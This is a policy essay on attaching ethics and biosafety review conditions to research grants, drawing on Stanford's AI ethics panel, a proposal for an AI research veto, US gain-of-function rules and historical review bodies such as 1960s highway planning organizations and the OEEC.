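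The institute first judged the applications on merit and sent the panel only those it wanted to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from a different one. They rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern. It cleared some projects with comments and asked the researchers on others to reply, sometimes more than once. One of the chairs handled this correspondence, and the first comments were anonymous, to avoid bad feeling between colleagues.

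The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%), three of which went through several rounds. It eventually supported all 41, though at least one member had wanted to veto several.

Some of the changes were specific. After the panel asked whether AI tutors would replace teachers, the team building them promised to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team, developing a noninvasive way to measure stress at work, had warned that oppressive employers or repressive governments might use it for surveillance, but had promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would address the risk. The researchers replied mainly about data protection and then agreed to explain the privacy features in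 every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although the promise would not restrain an employer who bought the technology.

The panel could recommend rejection, but the institute kept the final decision, so the review was advisory. Still, researchers who ignored the panel's questions would not get their money, and this was enough to get replies. The panel never recommended rejection in the first year, so it is unclear whether the institute would have followed such a recommendation.

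Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects. Researchers from 23 projects responded, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those the panel had asked for a reply. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those not asked for a reply would do so only if it were compulsory.

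The numbers are small, and the researchers were judging their own behavior. If nobody on the other 12 projects noticed any influence, the share would fall from 58% to about 38%. The survey had no baseline, and a few researchers had applied to the program because of the review, so they may already have cared about ethics. The survey did not include the large grants, all of which the panel had questioned.

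Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something the panel had influenced them to change, and two of these changes were substantial. One engineering team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others were at an early stage and expected an effect later. One researcher said the panel's advice on data collection might have changed the project, but the data had already been collected.

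Eleven interviewees agreed to some degree that such a panel should be able to reject projects, but five of them wanted rejection only after serious attempts to fix the problem. Several engineers were wary. One feared that funding decisions would turn into a combined score for scientific merit and social good, and another thought that worrying technologies were the ones researchers most needed to study.

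The organizers were already working with other funders at Stanford to extend the review beyond AI to fields such as sustainability and bioengineering. They expected an increase from 40 proposals to 100 or 400 to overwhelm the professors. They suggested having staff or junior researchers screen proposals first, which they thought could halve the panel's load.

### The case for a protected veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that panels without power cannot prevent AI research from ending up in weapons or mass surveillance. So many people handle a project, from the researcher to the office that licenses the invention, that each can blame another. A university that refuses military money loses it to a less scrupulous competitor. Writing an ethics statement can also make people feel they have done their duty when nothing has changed.

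Sahoo and colleagues propose a veto over the transfer and use of research. A committee could block a license or partnership if it found a credible risk from a list agreed in advance, such as use in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The law and the university's rules would protect committee members from retaliation. In the sample charter, the committee has eight members: three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer. A veto takes five votes. Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most at risk to hold the veto themselves, but under this charter the two community representatives would need three more votes to block anything.

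The paper includes a formal model, which is a toy: its authors assumed the parameters, and they call them "magic numbers". In the model, the share of harm that ethics review prevents is

*I = D × ρ × r*

where *D* is the amount of ethics documentation, *ρ* (rho) is how enforceable responsibility is, and *r* is how much restraint the actors show, all between 0 and 1. Without a veto, *ρ* = αⁿ⁻¹/n, where *n* is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance that each one coordinates. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, *ρ* is about 0.13. Competition brings *r* down to 0.15. Even with full documentation (*D* = 1), review then prevents only about 2% of the harm.

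With a veto, the model sets *ρ* to 1 and *r* to the level the veto is supposed to enforce. If that level is 0.9, review prevents 90% of the harm. The dramatic difference is therefore an assumption, not a finding. If people respected the veto only one time in five, *ρ* would be 0.2 and review would prevent 18% of the harm, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

The historical examples are mixed as well. Sahoo and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can refuse to certify that a country is obeying the rules on nuclear material. But the agency cannot impose sanctions. It refers violations to the UN Security Council, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states can protect themselves and their allies there.

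The paper's model clause for National Science Foundation grants is the part a funder could most easily copy. It requires a university to set up a committee with at least two professors, one ethics or policy expert and two people from communities the research might affect. The committee must review all grant-funded research involving autonomous systems before the university publishes it, licenses it or forms a commercial partnership. The university must keep public records of the committee's decisions.

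This clause gives the committee an advisory role, not a veto, because it requires the committee's review but not its approval. The clause also has no deadline, appeal or penalty, although the paper discusses all of these elsewhere. The phrase "involving autonomous systems" is too broad, since it would cover research on robot vacuum cleaners.

Critics of vetoes worry that someone with an interest in the outcome will capture the committee. Sahoo and colleagues accept that governments have used national security as an excuse to suppress inconvenient research, but reply that the alternative is no governance at all, with military use certain to continue. That is too stark, because their own paper describes export controls that already limit the transfer of military technology. Their safeguards are more persuasive: narrow triggers, published decisions, appeals and a yearly review of each veto.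 But no rule about committee votes prevents a government that controls the grant from rewriting the condition. The university may also capture the committee, since it would probably choose the members and lose licensing income from a veto.

They estimate that review would take 30 to 60 days, a modest delay in a project lasting years. Under their model clause, however, a project that produced four papers and one license would go to the committee five times, for a total of 150 days of waiting at 30 days each, though researchers could do other work meanwhile. They also argue that everyone would face the same delay if the rule were universal, but a condition on grants wouldn't apply to a company using its own money.

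Academic freedom is the hardest objection to the clause to answer. Sahoo and colleagues say repeatedly that a veto should not restrict inquiry or publication, but their clause requires review before publication. In AI, publication is difficult to separate from transfer anyway, because a researcher who publishes a model's code and data has also transferred the model to everyone. Bernstein and colleagues answer the objection at Stanford by saying that researchers can still seek money elsewhere. This is a good answer for one program at one university, but it gets weaker as more funders adopt the condition.

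A narrower veto looks defensible. It would cover licenses and partnerships, use the paper's list of triggers, require the committee's approval, and include a 30-day limit and an independent appeal.

### American conditions on risky biology

The US government has gone much further in biology than Stanford did in AI. Its experience mostly shows the risk of changing the rules before the replacement is ready.

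In May 2024 the White House issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*. "Dual use" research could do good but could also be misused to cause harm. The policy merged three earlier ones and divided risky research into two categories, each with its own biological agents, experimental outcomes and risk assessment. Category 2 covered research that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Universities and agencies had until May 6, 2025, to prepare.

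On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. Universities had already drawn up plans to meet the 2024 requirements. NIH withdrew its notice on how to implement those requirements, and by May 9 no other agency had told universities what to do instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Reason (2025) reported that by September the order's deadlines for new restrictions had passed without a policy.

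The replacement is dated July 20, 2026, and agencies have 180 days from then to issue guidance. The suspension continues until they have issued it and the national review body exists. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. These projects are in effect subject to binding review by a body that does not yet exist. A funder can avoid this by keeping the old rules in force until the new body can hear cases.

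Under the new policy, researchers must state in writing whether their proposal is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. A university official certifies each application, and the funding agency checks the researcher's answer. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of the banned research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or university that fails to recognize and report such work can lose the grant and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

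Stanford asked researchers to think about almost any harm to society and then discussed it with them. The biology policy covers fewer kinds of harm, bans the worst cases and carries penalties. The difference makes sense, because a biased tutoring program can be corrected after release and an escaped virus may not be. But the biology policy depends much more on how it defines what needs review.

### Lists and judgment as triggers

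A list-based trigger covers named items, such as particular viruses or equipment, while a judgment-based trigger covers any project that might produce a specified result. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the American change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach centered on the possible consequences of research. The change was less abrupt than that suggests, since Category 2 of the 2024 policy already depended on what researchers could reasonably expect an experiment to produce.

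The table applies simple versions of both triggers to four projects.

| Project | Trigger: a list of viruses | Trigger: could it make an agent more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing old samples of a listed virus | Review | No review |
| Altering a listed virus so that it may spread more easily | Review | Review |
| Making the same change to a newly found virus that is not on the list | No review | Review |
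| Growing an unlisted bacterium in a way that might make it resist a drug | No review | Depends who answers |

Lists are predictable, because a university administrator can apply one without understanding the experiment and a researcher knows in advance whether her work needs review. But a list always lags behind the science, and it sends harmless work on listed agents to review. A condition that relies on judgment covers the new virus, but people will disagree about cases like the bacterium.

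Under the wording of the 2026 policy, this disagreement can determine whether a project goes ahead. Research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, falls under the policy's ban if it could also have serious consequences for society. Research that "could potentially" produce the same outcomes can receive funding after review. A researcher therefore has to decide whether a risk is substantial or merely possible. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter rules, told reporters that the policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice. Other scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it was a poor fit for rules aimed at catastrophes.

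A judgment-based trigger also relies on the person who wants the money to say whether the project needs review. The policy lets the national body audit up to a quarter of researchers' "no" answers. Hiding an experiment the board would forbid could save the university $110,000. If auditors checked a quarter of these answers, spotted every false one and always cancelled the $1 million grant, the expected loss would be $250,000 and hiding the experiment would not pay. If they spotted only one in four of the false answers they checked, the expected loss would fall to $62,500 and hiding it would pay.

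Gold and Purves want criteria that are as clear as a list but have no arbitrary cutoffs. A numerical limit, such as the computing power threshold in the EU's AI Act, treats two nearly identical projects differently if they fall on either side of it. They propose yes-or-no questions instead, including whether a project needs specialist chips, uses cloud computing, or relies on services that do, such as large language models. A yes to any question sends the project to ethics review. These questions are easy to answer, but the one about services would now send far too many projects to review, including that of a historian who uses a chatbot to sort her notes.

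NTI's guidance combines the two approaches. Funders first ask whether a project involves pathogens with known epidemic potential, modifications that could enable large-scale harm, or agents whose risk is unknown. An appendix gives an explicitly incomplete list of examples. If all the answers are no, the special review ends there. Otherwise the funder assesses the project in detail, including whether a safer experiment could achieve the same public health goal. The quick questions exempt most projects from the detailed assessment, where people with more time and information make the difficult judgments.

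Funders can also attach a condition to purchases. A 2024 White House framework called on agencies to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The May 2025 order required officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. NTI also recommends using suppliers that screen. The supplier sees what the laboratory ordered, so this check doesn't rely on the researcher's view of the risk. But it misses experiments that need no purchased DNA.

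### Writing the clause

After the trigger, the most important choice is when to review. If a program has 400 applicants and funds 40, reviewing every application takes ten times as much work as reviewing only the winners. Both Stanford and NTI put the review after the judgment of merit. But researchers should consider the risks earlier, while they can still change the design. The 2026 policy calls for a first analysis with the application and a full one only if the agency is considering funding the project. For experiments late in a project, the funder can hold back part of the money until the researcher reaches that stage and has a definite plan to submit for review.

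The clause should list the documents the board needs, because applicants may answer a request for "information about risks" with an essay. NTI's guidance suggests several useful ones: confirmation that a qualified safety officer has approved the proposal and the laboratory, a security plan, a plan for handling sensitive results before publication, and a plan for pausing if something unexpected happens.

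The board also needs a firm deadline. The 2026 policy gives the national body 90 days, but only "to the extent practicable". The board's deadline should run from the day it has all the documents, and the clause should limit how often the board can pause it by asking for more.

The condition also needs to cover what happens if the board does not respond. An overworked board will approve its most difficult cases by accident if silence counts as approval, but counting silence as refusal lets the board stop a project without giving a reason. Silence can safely count as approval for low-risk work. If the research could cause irreversible harm, it is better to pass the file to a second body and give the researcher extra time.

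Research rarely goes as planned, so an approval should cover a particular plan and not the whole project. Researchers can record small changes in a log. If a change affects the risk or a result is surprising, they should stop work until the board has reviewed it.

Penalties should distinguish between mistakes and concealment. If a researcher loses her grant for reporting a dangerous result, others will keep quiet about theirs. The 2026 policy allows penalties for failing to recognize a dangerous result as well as for failing to report it, so it can punish misjudgment as well as dishonesty. Under the compliance test, a small automatic penalty is enough for a late report, but secret experiments need a large one.

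Both the approvals and the clause requiring review should expire. Stanford planned to look at projects again each year through their annual reports, and the 2026 policy requires a yearly evaluation by the local entity. If the clause has an expiry date, the funder has to decide whether the condition has been worth the trouble before renewing it.

Here is how the clause might read for the influenza grant, with a binding review by the six universities' biosafety board:

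1. The University must obtain the Board's written approval before it starts any experiment that (a) alters a virus listed in Annex A, or (b) could reasonably be expected to make any virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. If in doubt, the University must ask the Board, which will answer within five working days.
2. The Agency will pay $800,000 at the start. Once it has the Board's approval, it will pay the other $1.2 million in six quarterly installments and release the remaining computing time.
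3. The University must send the Board its experimental plan, the safety officer's assessment, an explanation of why no safer experiment would answer the question, and a plan for pausing the work.
4. The Board must approve the plan, approve it with changes or refuse it within 45 days of receiving these documents, and give written reasons. It may stop the clock once, for up to 15 days, to request more information.
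5. If the Board misses its deadline, the file passes to the Reserve Panel, which has 30 days to decide. Silence is never approval. The Agency will extend the grant by the length of any delay beyond these limits.
6. The University or any member of the Board may appeal within 20 days to three experts whom neither the Agency nor the six universities employ. The experts must decide within 30 days, and their decision is final. No experiment may start until the time for appeal has passed and the experts have decided any appeal.
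7. If a result or a change of plan creates a new risk of the kind described in paragraph 1, the University must stop the experiment and tell the Board and the Agency within 24 hours. It may resume when the Board agrees. The Agency will not penalize the University for a result that it reports on time.
8. The Agency will withhold $20,000 for each late report. If the University starts an experiment without approval or conceals a result, the Agency will cancel all unpaid installments and refuse applications from the research group for two years. The Agency may not waive these penalties.
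9. The University must include these terms in its contract with anyone who carries out part of the work.
10. Each approval lapses after 12 months. This clause will not apply to grants made more than three years from today unless the Agency publishes an assessment of how it has worked and renews it.

If the Board meets its deadline and nobody appeals, the University waits at most 60 days for a decision (45 for the review and 15 for questions). If the Board misses its deadline, the Reserve Panel's 30 days bring the total to 90. The quarterly installments keep some money at risk during most of the project, but only $200,000 remains by the last quarter, so the two-year ban has to be the main deterrent then.

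The clause also assumes that the Board, the Reserve Panel and the appeal experts are in place when the University signs. If they are not, the University could spend its $800,000 on sequencing and simulations and then have nobody to ask for permission to continue.

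## Getting new review bodies set up by a deadline

If no review body exists yet, a funder can set a deadline and refuse to pay anyone who does not have a working one by then. The United States did this with highway money in 1962. Less than three years later, by the federal government's count, every urban area covered by the law had met the condition. Congress used the same method in other programs over the next decade. Some of the resulting bodies still operate, and others closed soon after the federal money stopped.

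### The 1962 highway condition

In the early 1960s the United States was building the Interstate system, a planned 41,000 miles of freeway. State highway departments built the roads and the federal government paid 90% of the cost. Work went quickly in open country and slowly in cities, where many interests felt entitled to veto a project, as Johnson explains in *The 1962 Highway Act*. In April 1962 President Kennedy proposed that federal officials approve an urban highway only if they found it consistent with a development plan for the whole metropolitan area (Weingroff 2013, *Busting the Trust*).

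Congress passed a requirement that was easier to meet in the Federal-Aid Highway Act of October 1962. After July 1, 1965, the Secretary of Commerce could not approve highway programs in urban areas of more than 50,000 people unless the projects were based on "a continuing, comprehensive transportation planning process". States and local communities had to run the process cooperatively. Officials called it the 3C process, for continuing, comprehensive and cooperative.

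The act required an activity but did not specify who should carry it out. The Bureau of Public Roads, which ran the highway program within the Commerce Department, had to work out what kind of organization the activity needed. Many urban areas had no capable agency, so the Bureau required them to create one or make an equivalent arrangement between existing agencies. The organization had to cover the whole urban area, which usually included several cities and counties that had never planned roads together.

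In March 1963 the Bureau issued a memorandum explaining the three adjectives. "Comprehensive" meant studying ten subjects, including population, land use, travel patterns, zoning and parks. "Continuing" meant updating the plan from time to time. "Cooperative" meant cooperation between agencies at the same level of government as well as between levels. That summer Rex Whitton, the head of the Bureau, told a House subcommittee he also expected a formal agreement between the state highway department and the local governments, or an area-wide agency that could act for them.

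This left the states and cities a little over two years. Weiner reports that all 224 urbanized areas covered by the act had a planning process under way by the deadline.

### Why the planning bodies appeared so quickly

Weiner attributes the speed to the growing momentum of the highway program and the money that two federal agencies put into planning. The momentum mattered because the states badly wanted the highway funding that the condition put at risk. If a city's section of the Interstate cost $50 million, for example, the federal government would pay $45 million of it, while a thorough planning study for a large urban area cost about $2 million. The Bureau also had to make a finding about each area before approving its projects, so a state could not expect a missing process to go unnoticed.

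The planning money came partly from the highway program. Before 1962, states could set aside 1.5% of their federal highway money for planning and research, but they could also ask to spend it on construction. The act removed the construction option, so a state with $100 million in federal highway money had to spend $1.5 million on planning and research or lose it. The state could also add another $500,000. Since spending the $1.5 million on planning no longer left less for roads, highway departments had little reason to economize on planning. The Housing and Home Finance Agency, which gave grants for city planning, shared the cost of the new studies with the Bureau.

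The Bureau also supplied most of the technical knowledge. Its staff wrote manuals on forecasting population, coding land use and predicting which roads drivers would choose. Six of the ten manuals that Weiner lists came out before the deadline. The Bureau used the manuals as textbooks in a two-week course for working planners and engineers, and sent people to help local agencies apply the methods. It also gave away computer programs, including one for assigning traffic to roads. An agency that preferred another approach had to invent its own methods and write its own software. Johnson adds that universities set up special courses to train planners for the new bodies. He thinks this training was vital, though it attracted little attention.

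Handing out a standard method made it easier to comply, but it also limited what the new bodies could study. The Bureau's models were designed for deciding where to put large roads over the next 20 years. According to Weiner, critics were complaining by the late 1960s that the models took too much time and data and were unsuited to studying cheaper options such as traffic management or charging drivers. A funder that gave every new biosafety board the same checklist could limit what those boards examine in much the same way.

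Some areas already had a body that others could copy. During the 1950s, the public rejected reformers' proposals for metropolitan governments in several cities, but the discussion made people more willing to accept regional planning commissions, which could study a whole urban area without governing it. Johnson says the drafters of the 1962 act relied on this experience. In southeastern Wisconsin, for instance, the governor had created a commission in 1960 at the request of seven counties, with 21 unpaid members, three from each county. In 1963 it began a study of land use and transportation that compared three ways the region might grow, with a transportation plan for each.

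Many states had also started planning before the law required it. Whitton testified in 1963 that states and cities had completed about 200 urban transportation studies. John Mackie, president of the state highway officials' association, said compliance would not be very difficult because the requirements matched what states had been doing voluntarily for several years. His testimony appears in the Federal Highway Administration's *Hearings on Implementation of Section 134*. Section 134 is the part of the highway code that contains the condition.

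Part of this voluntary work was a response to the expected law, so the condition may have had some of its effect before Congress passed it. In March 1962 the association's executive secretary told state officials that they could still deal with urban planning "before a federal directive appears", and that 39 highway departments had set up some kind of urban unit (Federal Highway Administration, *Excerpts From the April 1962 Issue of American Highways*).

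It is hard to tell how much the condition achieved by itself, because the money, manuals and deadline arrived together and applied to every large urban area, leaving no similar areas without them. The best comparison might be between towns just above and just below 50,000 people, since only the larger ones had to comply. If the smaller towns had also begun ongoing, area-wide planning by 1965, the highway program's general growth would be a likelier cause than the condition.

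### What "under way" meant

The requirement had become easier to meet during the three years before the deadline. In May 1962, while Congress was considering the bill, a Chicago newspaper quoted Whitton as warning that places without completed plans by July 1965 would get no federal money. A year later he told the House subcommittee that Congress had "wisely required a planning process, not a complete plan".

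Members of Congress were pressing him in that direction. George Fallon, who chaired the hearing, said there was already evidence of delays long enough to make many areas miss the deadline. He wanted to finish the Interstate system by 1972 and was ready to amend the law if the planning condition got in the way. William Cramer, a member from Florida, argued that Congress had included the condition partly to speed up construction by settling conflicts early.

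If the act had required finished plans, many areas would probably have missed the deadline. The Wisconsin study took three and a half years, even with a commission that already existed. If it had begun on the day the act passed, it would have ended about nine months after the deadline. With so many areas late, the Bureau would have had to stop urban highway building in much of the country or ignore the law. Because the act required areas only to have started planning, Congress could leave the deadline unchanged.

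The weakness of this approach was already visible in Washington, D.C. Louis Prentiss, a retired general who spoke for the road builders, told the subcommittee that the capital had long had a cooperative planning process much like the one in the new law. Yet it had never adopted a comprehensive transportation plan. He thought that not requiring a plan might do harm in the long run.

Agencies in the capital barely cooperated. A federal transit agency had recommended a rail system and a review of several planned freeways. Prentiss, the city's highway director, said the agency first briefed him on its plans on October 10, 1962, and its printed report was out by November 1. Frederick Clarke, the city's engineer commissioner, testified that the planning agencies could agree on almost nothing in the highway program. Both men wanted freeways, so they had reason to blame the transit agency, but the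 dates suggest hardly any consultation. A city with this little cooperation might still have passed the 1965 test.

Weiner's figure of 224 should be read with caution because he takes it from E. H. Holmes, who had been director of planning at the Bureau, which judged whether each area had complied and wanted to keep building. Since every area was counted as compliant, the figure also can't show how they differed. Weiner says that the quality and depth of planning varied greatly, and that most areas met the requirement through ad hoc arrangements rather than permanent regional agencies.

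### Whose purposes the condition served

Morehouse (1969) argued in *The 1962 Highway Act: A Study in Artful Interpretation* that the Bureau had read the condition to suit the state highway departments, which wanted to keep control of highway decisions and avoid further delays to the Interstates. In Morehouse's account, the departments' concerns shaped the Bureau's rules much more than the interests of city planners did.

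In 1961 the departments' association adopted a policy of cooperative planning under which the states would still make the final decisions on highway projects. Another policy statement, which the Federal Highway Administration has reproduced, opposed giving any federal agency outside the Commerce Department the power to approve the departments' projects and objected to making federal training a requirement for receiving highway money.

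Johnson's article was partly a reply to Morehouse's. He accepted that the program emphasized highways and that the Bureau had taken care not to slow construction, but said that Congress had never meant the condition to obstruct roads. He thought the Bureau had been firm enough to get planning started and flexible enough to keep it going. Local officials had gained a regular part in decisions that highway engineers used to make alone. He also pointed out that Congress had used similar requirements in laws on transit, water, air quality, health and crime.

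Johnson and Morehouse mostly agree about what happened but disagree about the purpose of the condition. The 1963 hearing supports Johnson's view of what Congress intended, or at least what the members who oversaw highways intended. Morehouse has the better case if the standard is Kennedy's request for a balance between roads and public transport. Weingroff likewise finds that the 3C process had little effect on the fights over urban Interstates, because state highway agencies oversaw the planning and wanted to build the roads.

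The rules on spending also left the planners little to decide. A state could not spend Interstate money on a railway, even if a planning body concluded that a city needed one more than a freeway. In 1970 the governor of Massachusetts, Francis Sargent, put two planned Boston expressways on hold and ordered a study of whether to build them. When he decided against them in 1972, the state risked losing hundreds of millions of dollars. A review body is unlikely to reject projects often if its own region loses the money each time. In 1973 Congress let states withdraw certain urban Interstate sections and spend an equivalent amount on transit.

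### From temporary studies to permanent organizations

By 1968 most areas had finished their first plan or were close to it, and the ad hoc groups could have disbanded. That May, the Federal Highway Administration, formerly the Bureau, required each area to prepare a plan for continuing the work. Each area had to say who would monitor changes in travel and development, and had to update its forecasts every five years so that the plan always covered the next 20 years.

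The permanent bodies still lacked an assured income of their own, because the 1.5% went to the states, which decided how to use it. In the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1973, Congress set aside another 0.5% of federal highway money for the metropolitan agencies responsible for comprehensive transportation planning. The states received it in proportion to their urban population and had to make it available to those agencies. According to Weingroff, this money led to the designation or strengthening of metropolitan planning organizations (MPOs) around the country. An MPO is a board of local officials and transportation agencies that plans for an urban area.

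The same year, the Department of Transportation, which now ran both highway and transit programs, required each urbanized area to submit a yearly work program before it could receive planning money. The work program had to list every transportation planning activity, with the agency responsible and the source of funds for each. This gave federal officials something more concrete to check than whether a planning process was under way.

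Even so, the plans were often unrealistic. A national study in 1974 collected the long-range plans of states and urban areas and found that they called for far more money than was likely to be available. The 1962 condition had not required a plan that the region could afford, and an organization can hold meetings and publish a plan every year without making difficult choices between projects.

### Area-wide review of grant applications

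The highway condition covered one program, but by the mid-1960s the federal government was also paying for hospitals, sewers, airports and housing in the same cities, often without any check on whether the projects fitted together. Section 204 of the Demonstration Cities and Metropolitan Development Act of 1966 required applicants for many of these grants to send their applications to an area-wide planning agency for comment. The requirement applied to applications made after June 30, 1967.

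The review agency had to consist of local elected officials, so many areas set up new agencies or put elected officials on the boards of existing ones. Weiner reports that only six metropolitan areas lacked a review agency by the end of 1969. Johnson counted 233 metropolitan areas at about that time, so roughly 97% had one within about three years of the law.

Setting up review bodies by the deadline was easier than it looks, partly because the highway condition had already produced planning bodies in every large urban area. From 1965 the federal government also offered planning grants to regional organizations of public officials, which encouraged the growth of councils of governments, voluntary associations of the cities and counties in a region. An existing body could often become the review agency by changing its board. The review was also advisory, so local governments risked little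 by agreeing to it.

In July 1969 the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, extended the system through instructions called Circular A-95. Governors designated a "clearinghouse" for the state and one for each metropolitan area. Review agencies had complained that they often saw applications only once they were finished, too late to suggest much, so the circular required applicants to give early notice. A town that wanted federal money for a sewage plant, for example, had to tell the clearinghouses as soon as it decided to apply. The clearinghouses then had 30 days to say whether they were interested or to arrange for coordination with other agencies. If a neighboring town was also planning a plant, the two towns could discuss a joint one before either had paid for a design.

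The circular helped combine some of the scattered planning bodies, because regions increasingly gave transportation planning to the agency that served as clearinghouse. Other programs had the opposite effect. Johnson complained that the new federal requirements had produced a "plethora" of planning organizations with overlapping territories, because each field preferred its own. He thought highway officials were more cooperative than most, but by 1968 even they had merged their planning with other fields' planning in only 69 of the 233 metropolitan areas. When several funders copy a successful condition, each may create a separate body in the same place.

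By the early 1980s officials were criticizing A-95 as rigid and full of unnecessary paperwork, and President Reagan revoked it in July 1982. Its replacement, *Executive Order 12372* (Federal Register, 1982), aimed for "a strengthened federalism" by relying on state and local governments to coordinate and review federal aid. Each state could design its own review process or have none. If a state had one, federal agencies had to accept its recommendations, negotiate a solution or explain in writing why not. This gave the recommendations more weight than comments had under A-95, but regional councils lost their guaranteed role. The order did not repeal the 1966 law, so that law's narrower review requirement remained.

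Many regional councils closed during the 1980s, and others shrank. Their number fell from more than 600 in the late 1970s to somewhat over 500 about a decade later. The end of A-95 was only one cause, because Congress and the Reagan administration were also cutting most of the grants that had paid for regional planning. The surviving councils often turned to services that their member governments would pay for, or to running programs for the states. A 2011 count found 556 councils, 165 of which also ran an MPO. Their national association, in NARC (2026), still describes them as bringing elected officials together across city and county lines to plan and deliver services, including transportation, housing and job training. The association lobbies for the councils, but its account at least confirms that they are still active.

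The Des Moines regional planning commission began in 1965 and later became a council that also ran employment programs. The council closed in 1983 after a federal investigation found that it had mismanaged grants for those programs. Its transportation planning committee carried on and became the region's MPO. The region still needed such a body to receive highway money.

### Marshall aid and the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation

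An offer of American money led to an international coordinating body even faster after the Second World War. On June 5, 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall offered to help Europe recover if the European countries first agreed on a joint program. He did not want to negotiate with each government over its list of needs. The Soviet Union refused to take part, and Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out under Soviet pressure. Sixteen other countries met in Paris in July.

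The governments had a strong reason to agree, since most were running out of dollars to pay for food, fuel and machinery. Their first draft mainly added up what each government wanted and came to about $29 billion. American officials told them Congress would never accept it. The report they finished in September asked for about $22 billion and promised cooperation on production and trade.

The US government also wanted a permanent organization. The Economic Cooperation Act, which President Truman signed on April 3, 1948, made continued aid depend on continued cooperation among the participating countries. Thirteen days later, ten months after Marshall's speech, the sixteen governments and the western occupation zones of Germany signed the convention of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC). The 1947 conference had provided a template for the organization and many of its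 people.

The Americans had hoped the OEEC would have real authority over national policies. Britain in particular opposed that, and the organization generally acted only when its members agreed unanimously. But the United States gave it an unusually important job, which was to recommend how to divide the aid. Each government had to submit its program to the others, who knew that more aid for one country meant less for the rest. The members agreed on a division for the first year only after a small committee drew up a proposal. In 1949 they were deadlocked again, and two senior officials worked out a division that the governments accepted.

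American planning bodies could recommend every road in their region and leave someone else to deal with the shortage of money. The OEEC's members had to divide a limited sum, which gave them a reason to question each other's figures. But having to divide the money also made them bargain over shares, which is different from judging which projects would do the most good. The United States kept the final decision on the aid.

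The OEEC continued after the aid ended in the early 1950s. By then it was also helping its members remove import limits and settle payments with each other, and they wanted this work to continue. In 1961 it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with the United States and Canada as full members.

### Health systems agencies

Health planning had a different outcome. Johnson listed a 1966 act supporting area-wide health planning among the laws that followed the highway model. The agencies it paid for had little power, and Congress replaced them with health systems agencies in the National Health Planning and Resources Development Act of 1974. Each new agency's job was to plan its region's health care and discourage hospitals from adding beds and expensive machines the region did not need.

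Governors proposed the boundaries of the regions, and the federal government chose and funded an agency for each. Consumers had to form a majority on each agency's board, which also included doctors, hospitals and other providers. When a hospital wanted to add a wing, the agency reviewed the proposal and advised the state, which granted or refused a "certificate of need". The agency could also block some federal health grants in its region, unless the federal government overruled it.

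About 200 agencies existed within roughly two years. Federal set-up money and earlier organizations helped, as they had with the highway bodies, since many of the new agencies grew out of agencies from 1966. On paper, the new agencies had more influence than the A-95 clearinghouses, and their boards depended less on the people they reviewed.

But the agencies gained powerful opponents and had few defenders. Hospitals and doctors disliked the reviews, and early research found little sign that certificates of need held down hospital spending. The Reagan administration preferred to rely on competition. Congress cut the agencies' funding from 1981 and allowed governors to do without them, then repealed the law in 1986. Most of the agencies closed, but a few survived with state or local support, including some in New York and Virginia.

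The agencies were easy to close because the federal government paid most of their costs and the law barred them from taking money from most organizations with a financial stake in health care. The restriction protected their independence but left few others to pay when federal support ended. Hospitals earned most of their income from insurers and government health programs, so for them an agency's review was mainly an obstacle. By contrast, local officials had reason to defend an MPO because it gave them a say over money that was coming to their region anyway.

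### What made the bodies fast and what made them last

In all four cases, recipients wanted the money on offer or were counting on money they could lose. The new bodies could also build on regional commissions, the Paris conference or the older health agencies, so these cases don't show how long it would take to create a body in a field where nobody had done similar work. They also don't show that a strict deadline is necessary. The OEEC had no fixed date and took the least time, though its members' urgent need for dollars put similar pressure on them.

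The bodies that lasted either kept a source of money tied to them, as the MPOs did, or had other work that their members valued, as the OEEC and many regional councils did. A body's power did not determine whether it lasted. The health agencies could do more to stop a project than the clearinghouses could, but they disappeared more completely. With only four cases, and politics changing at the same time, this is only a plausible pattern.

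The six universities in the influenza example could follow the same steps. Their shared biosafety board would cost $300,000 a year. If the agency set aside 1.5% of its awards to them for the board, as the 1962 act did for planning and research, it would need to award them a total of $20 million a year. At 0.5%, the share Congress set aside for metropolitan planning in 1973, it would need to award $60 million. The agency could also give the board a model charter and train its first members.

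Two deadlines would work better than one. By the first, perhaps six months after the award, the universities would have to appoint the board's members and sign an agreement. By the second, the board would have to decide a trial case within its normal time limit and publish its reasons. The agency would withhold the money for risky experiments until the board had done both. The 1962 act set only the first kind of deadline, which a body can easily meet while doing very little, as some of the country committees that the Global Fund requires for its health grants did.

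| Case | Deadline | Set-up money | Template | Power of the body | Time to creation | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway planning bodies (1962) | July 1, 1965 | 1.5% of highway money for planning and research, plus joint federal grants; 0.5% for metropolitan bodies from 1973 | Regional commissions and earlier traffic studies | Projects had to come out of the planning process, but states kept control | Under three years for all 224 areas to start | Yes, as MPOs |
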